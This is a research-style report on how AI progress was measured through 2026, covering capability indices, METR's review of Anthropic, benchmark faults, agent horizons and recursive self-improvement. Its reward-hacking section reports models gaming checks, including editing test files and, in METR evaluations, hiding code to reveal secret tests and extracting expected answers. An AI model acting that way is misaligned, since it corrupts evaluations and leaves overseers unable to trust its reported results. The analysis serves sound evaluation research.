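| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

OpenAI made a large jump with its first reasoning models and then improved steadily. Anthropic also made a jump, of more than seven points, with its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but slower gains followed, so Anthropic's average rate of improvement hardly changed until late 2025. The rate then rose to 22 points a year if measured up to Fable 5, or 18 if measured up to Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower.

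Both companies' progress is consistent with a steady overall trend because that trend counts only models that set a record. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was more than three points behind OpenAI's, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Much of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up, so it had little effect on the overall trend.

Anthropic's later break may instead have come from coding agents starting to speed up its research. If so, the break might be the start of a continuing acceleration, whereas a one-time change in training would raise the rate only once. OpenAI's record casts some doubt on this explanation. OpenAI uses coding agents too, but its rate rose only from about 13 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro to about 16 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have had better agents or used them better, but public scores cannot show whether it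 did.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its review on 5 November. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. It mainly used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

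The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The company's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models could still see steady progress apart from a single step up at Mythos.

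The choice of where to split the series matters even more. In the scores Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, growth was 1.9 times as fast after the split as before it when the series was split at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast when it was split at Opus 4.6, about two months later. Todd notes that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend when converted to the public scale.

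METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so computation growth cannot explain the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that the number is very uncertain. Combined with the 1.9 figure, this would mean that Anthropic's rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes advances on its own. In informal polls, users of the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

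METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. That fits an April 2026 statement from Anthropic, which andsoitis shared on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic traced its unusually large recent gain to "specific human research advances" that its models had not meaningfully helped with. On this evidence, coding agents explain why the fast progress continued better than they explain how it started. If their contribution keeps growing, Anthropic's rate of progress should rise again, which would count against the idea of a single change.

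Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

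METR warns that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. It saw no shortage of computation, data or ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of these limits changed several times during the review.

### Greenblatt's forecast and what happened in 2026

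In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, observed that companies had greatly scaled up RL over the previous year without any very large jump in ability. He had thought very fast progress was possible in 2025, with horizons reaching eight hours by August. METR's horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term, but he thought the faster pace might be a one-time gain from o3.

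Greenblatt concluded that progress would feel fairly steady for a year or two and that the horizon would double about every 170 days. He also warned that RL on a fixed base model might bring diminishing returns, since developers had not scaled it for long enough to rule them out.

The ECI supports his forecast of steady progress. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, no new record was more than 3.2 points above the previous one, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate. His forecast for the time horizon was too slow. If it had doubled every 170 days, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.2's six and a half hours to between 10 and 11 hours by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR's lower bound for that model was 16 hours.

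During 2026, Greenblatt went from expecting progress to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be considerably faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives as one reason that AI had become more useful for AI research. He had also expected the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now estimated that it was about 20 times as long. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, that would mean 240 hours, or six working weeks. If RL helps most where a program can supply the reward, we would expect a large gap like this.

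*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computation and could no longer be scaled up so easily. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026. METR's time horizon cannot show whether the prediction was right, because METR ran out of sufficiently difficult tasks just as the slowdown was expected to begin.

### What a steady line leaves out

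Both measures plot ability against time and leave out how much computation each gain took. Under the log-linear law for RL, a developer that uses ten times as much computation each year gets a straight line, even though each year's gain takes far more computation than the last.

The cost of using the models can also rise without appearing in the scores. Epoch AI tests many models on their most expensive settings, and five of its 13 record-setting reasoning models are "pro" versions, which use more computation per question. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's scores rose by about 12 points a year if the endpoint is GPT-5.5 and by more than 16 if it is GPT-5.5 Pro.

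Finding out whether progress is getting more expensive would require measuring the ECI or the time horizon at a fixed budget each year. METR moved towards this in July 2026, when Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare agents as spending on them changes. A straight line on either measure is good evidence that models are still improving, but without fixed-budget data it cannot show whether critics are right that each improvement costs too much.

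## SWE-bench and real engineering work: how far coding scores can be trusted

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both depend heavily on programming tasks that software grades automatically. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue without seeing the tests used for grading. It passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the project's older tests still do.

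In 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. Part of the difficulty was unfair, because some issues were too vague and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved about 41% of these. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months, which looked like the levelling off that sceptics had predicted.

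### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One original fix, for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, included a new function called get_annotation. The tests load the function by that name, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the problem didn't describe. A change to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, but the problem described only one of them.

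The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, so at 80.9% there was little room left to improve without passing faulty problems. The slow progress of those six months is therefore poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at programming.

Some models had also learned answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One was a Django problem whose tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the issue never specified. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django.

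OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorised. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some of the original fixes. In one case Gemini did so from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorised, so outsiders cannot correct the scores for memorisation.

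OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

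Not all of these faults lower scores. By the agents' count, which is the lower one, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. By the engineers' count, those tasks were worth at least 14.4 points. Some of these passes may have come from tests that accept incomplete fixes, a fault the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. That leaves at least 3.6 points by the agents' count and 5 by the engineers' from tasks with other faults, where the model probably guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

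Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise, however. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, that would explain only 34.1 of the 57 points gained, so at least about 23 points came from sound tasks. Memorised answers could have inflated that gain too, though OpenAI found them much less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The scores are therefore better evidence that models improved than of how good they became.

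### When the same test gives the reward

Training environments, such as the 800,000 from Alibaba, come from the same kind of material as these benchmarks. If a similar share of their tests are faulty, the faults do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because RL trains the model to pass the faulty tests.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a repair. Two fix the bug completely, four fix only the case that the bug report mentions, and two fix nothing. With GRPO, the advantages depend on whether the test covers the other cases:

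| Attempts | Advantage with a thorough test | Advantage with an incomplete test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 complete fixes | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 partial fixes | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 failures | −0.58 | −1.73 |

With the incomplete test, training reinforces the partial fixes as strongly as the complete ones. There are also twice as many partial fixes, so the model mostly learns to write those.

An overly strict test causes a different problem by rejecting correct programs. Suppose all eight programs are correct, but only one happens to call its new function get_annotation, the name the test requires. That program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, although they differ only in a name. Over many such problems, the model learns to guess or recall what the original programmer wrote. If none of the eight programs uses the required name, the model learns nothing from that problem.

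Random faults in tests partly cancel out over a large collection, but incomplete tests consistently inflate scores because partial fixes can pass them and are nearly always easier to write than complete ones.

### Reward hacking

A partial fix can be an honest mistake, but a model can also earn its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a robotics example from Patel and AJ, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. In programming, an outside tester found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made all the tests pass by editing the test file instead of fixing the code.

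RL cannot distinguish such an attempt from a real solution, so it reinforces both. Engineers often discover a loophole only after a model has used it, but they can then close it. Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and active monitoring. Scoring each attempt with a test takes little work, but keeping the reward reliable takes continuing human work, which the first premise of the argument from code tends to leave out.

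The same behaviour also makes test scores less reliable. METR detected many cases of cheating when it tested GPT-5 in 2025 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). In June 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted the source code containing the expected answer.

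The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at the recent rate METR measured. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, though it would be a fair compromise if those attempts were spread evenly across tasks.

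METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. That judgment fits the lowest value, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate isn't due to the model alone.

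### Tasks without a clean pass or fail

Even a sound test that nobody cheats on covers only part of an engineer's job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases his criticism on differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, so few of them call for value judgements. None involves other agents, whether colleagues or competitors. Few require the model to save a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that METR's time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

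METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on tests. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. A passing fix may still be badly written, break the project's conventions or damage something that no test covers.

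*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of tasks that METR released on 20 November. The collection extends the time-horizon series beyond Mythos Preview, which had nearly exhausted the old tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By that account, progress on checkable tasks has not slowed the way some forecasters expected it would.

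The new collection also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. A score of zero on the design task could hide progress, because later models could produce much better designs and still score zero until one design was useful.

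### What programmers get done

Another way to check the scores is to measure what happens when programmers use the models. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR found that the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

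That trial used tools from early 2025. METR started a second one later that year, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The second trial probably missed much of the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those are likely the tasks where AI helps most. The results suggest that the tools improved, but they don't show by how much.

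The first trial is also a reason to distrust people's own estimates, such as the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported to METR, because the developers in the trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

Studies of output find larger effects, but these shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished product. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests doubled at one firm. Pull requests range from trivial to large, so doubling their number may not double the amount of useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

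Most of the extra code may be useful even though the amount of code rose 180% and releases rose only 30%. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77, of the time it took before, so a team can make 30% more of them. The rest of the time goes to other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to users. In this example, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Coding models could keep improving, but customers would notice less and less of the improvement until AI also sped up the other steps.

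### Horizons on the companies' own tasks

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for tasks that their own staff had given to AI agents. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these rates to estimate that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long, and OpenAI's on tasks about 16 minutes long. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

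For comparison, Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR horizons, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. This gave roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure.

Part of this gap comes from how METR defines a task's length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A job that METR would count as two and a half hours might take an OpenAI engineer 15 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold, which messier tasks could easily explain. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this explanation alone, and a factor of ten is the upper end of the estimate.

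Requiring 80% success also makes the agents look weaker. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents working alone complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 16-minute horizon at 80% success is consistent with 46% success on tasks about ten times as long, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

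Success depends at least as much on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. The rate was lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models.

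Agents did worst at building environments, which is a kind of programming, even though RL has concentrated on code. Their strengths and weaknesses therefore do not divide neatly between programming and other work. This weakness matters for RL because it needs a steady supply of new tasks with reliable checks. Alibaba's agent did much better, succeeding with about three quarters of its candidates, but it packaged existing projects whose fixes and tests people had already written. Designing a good task from scratch is harder, as METR's staff also found when they read the models' proposals.

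### Whether the gap is constant

Forecasters who rely on METR's trend can accept all of this and still argue that the gap matters little. If performance on real tasks always lags performance on benchmarks by the same factor, both improve at the same exponential rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, in 20 months agents would perform as well on real work as they do on benchmarks today. Naam himself points out that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

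His answer is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, because the company gives success rates for March as well: 23% on tasks of two to four hours and 13% on tasks of four to eight. METR's success curve, drawn through the two rates for each month at the geometric midpoints of the ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
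|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 to 4 months grows 3.4 to 3.9 times over the same seven months. At 50% success, the gap between the benchmark and real tasks therefore widened only by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, and the horizon on real tasks still shows fast exponential growth. At 80% success, the gap widened by a factor of nearly three. The five doublings would take a little over two years at the real-task growth rate for 50% success, and almost eight years at the rate for 80%.

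The two rows differ because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the calculation implies that they still fail a share of short ones. Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. If 10% of requests are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon stays short however capable it becomes. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but he had to estimate its size.

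The 80% row is also less certain, because it extrapolates a curve fitted at several hours down to a quarter of an hour, and it would change considerably if any of the four rates shifted by a few percentage points. However, it agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes for October.

OpenAI also did not give its agents the same tasks in both months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The true growth was slower than the table implies if researchers learned which jobs suit the agents, and faster if they started handing over harder jobs of the same length.

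How much the widening matters depends on the consequences of a failure. When tests or a quick look can catch a bad result, a team can use an agent that succeeds half the time and rerun it when it fails, and for such work the gap has grown only slightly. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, or one undetected mistake could do serious harm, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and even that may be too lenient. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), indicates that its researchers were still providing supervision, with a person stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

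## AI writing the code for AI research: whether it speeds progress

The last premise of the argument from code is that better coding models speed up AI research, and the supervision that OpenAI's researchers still provide is relevant to it. Researchers with a better coding model can write and debug experiments faster, so they run more of them. The extra experiments lead to better data, training methods and software, which the company uses to build its next model, and that model writes even better code. If each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates even with the same number of researchers and chips.

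Writing code faster saves working time, but speeding up experiments mostly requires more chips or programs that need less computation. Better ideas reduce the number of experiments a company has to run, but they depend on judgement about what is worth trying. A failure at any step of a research project can hold up the rest. OpenAI describes these steps as designing an improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs during training, and merging what works into the main training run.

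### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

If coding takes a share f of the research cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding is half the cycle and becomes ten times as fast, the whole runs 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half takes as long as before.

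| Coding's share of the cycle | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.3 times | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it has already run into this limit. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

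The formula holds only if the steps follow one another and the mix of work stays the same. Researchers often write the next experiment while the current one runs, in which case faster coding saves less time than the formula predicts. But faster coding can also help them save time elsewhere, for example by rewriting an experiment to need fewer chips or adding checks that catch a bug before an expensive run.

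### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they count scripts and experimental code. The production figure may be too low because the company's tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

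The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time it saves. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, also notes that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

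Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model and must still pass fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a speed-up of real training. The starting program must have been taking at least 52 times as long as necessary, and a company's main training code is unlikely to be that wasteful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that already achieves half of the possible efficiency and so can be made at most twice as fast. The task is better evidence that Claude can run a long series of small experiments towards a goal set by someone else.

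In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large portions under close direction, and none was at AL5.

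The six-month rise is striking, but the index measures who does the work. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model any sooner. Anthropic also produced all these figures from records that outsiders cannot see.

### Choosing what to try

There is less evidence that AI improves research ideas. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

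Those moments favour the models because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In a second set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model at Mythos Preview's level would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time. Researchers could still benefit from the models' suggestions if they could tell which ones to follow.

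In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

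### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI uses the term "intern" for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents write.

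Use of AI for research has grown. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher there used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices. In July, Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. This is a closer measure of research than lines of code, but OpenAI points out that its supply of chips had also grown significantly. Nobody can say how much of the increase came from AI without knowing how many experiments the same researchers would have run with the new chips but no agents.

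### Research without a fixed score

Most tests of AI on AI research give the agent a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no such number. They chose two papers that other researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The agent received each paper's central question, and the original authors, who had spent months on that question, graded its answer as they would a conference submission.

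The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. It did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent proposed directions close to those of the original authors, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. It then tested its hypotheses on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It put its drafts through dozens of rounds of automated review, none of which recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections the authors later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent,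 and both papers broke the conference's technical rules.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have avoided that bias, but it is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. In this study, both graders were confident, and the faults they found were basic. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated one of the projects and failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

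These agents worked without human guidance from the question to the finished paper. In a laboratory, a researcher could have looked at the small datasets on the first day and asked for better ones. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models could not replace a researcher, but much weaker evidence about how much they could speed one up.

### How much faster progress has become

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published in September, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's November review is consistent with that, although it found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, to 1.9 times its old level. METR's estimates imply that the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level even without AI. AI would then have multiplied it by 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

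The bottleneck formula gives the same 1.6 if half of the research cycle becomes four times as fast. Every number involved is uncertain, so the match doesn't confirm the figure. But it does show that a company could progress less than twice as fast even if its staff were several times as productive, as they reported in the survey. OpenAI's experience looks similar, since the company credits automation with only part of its pretraining gains in 2026.

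### When the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway loop, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Suppose each gain in a model's ability makes the next equally large gain take 20% more research. If the better model raises research output by 30%, the next gain takes 1.2/1.3, or 92%, of the time the last one took, and after ten rounds a gain takes less than half as long as the first. If the better model raises output by only 10%, each gain takes 9% longer than the last, and after ten rounds a gain takes 2.4 times as long as the first.

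Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, turn this into a condition that someone could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff or training computation. This requires

r × a × c > 1

Here c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient, so that reaching a given level of ability takes 1/e of the training computation. The variable a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines people, AI agents and computation for experiments.

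They take c to be 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data on scores and training computation, and r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then becomes a > 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. At these values, tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. If those 7 points alone tripled research effort, efficiency could triple again the next year with no extra people or chips.

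The estimate of a is based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI in engineering. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold for the loop. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow about 12-fold.

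The result is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues readily admit. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ widely, and the threshold moves with them:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the value they use) | 15% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

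With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average, and the benefit of AI has probably grown with each model. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been 19% per point, above the 15% threshold.

A correction in the other direction is at least as large, because the fourfold gain applies only to people's work, and research effort also includes computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They model each input's contribution as its share of spending, so making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 4, or 1.6. Over 16 points, that is 3% per point, well below even the lowest threshold in the table.

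In a September essay, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the 9% figure, the shortfall in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is only 1.7 times. With 3%, it is a little over five times, within Naam's range. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether faster staff speed up all of research or only the part that people do.

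Naam still expects very rapid progress, and a loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. If x = r × a × c is below 1, a company that keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate eventually improves its algorithms at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without the loop. That is 2.3 times as fast at 9% per point and 1.2 times at 3%.

### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

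The need for computation matters more as AI research becomes more automated, since a company can run many more copies of an agent long before it can build many more data centres. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose people and agents make up a third of research effort, experiments make up the rest, and the computation for experiments stays fixed. Research effort then grows as follows:

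| Increase in effective researchers | Chips hard to replace (elasticity 0.5) | Intermediate (elasticity 1) | Chips easy to replace (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 times | 10 times | 126 times |

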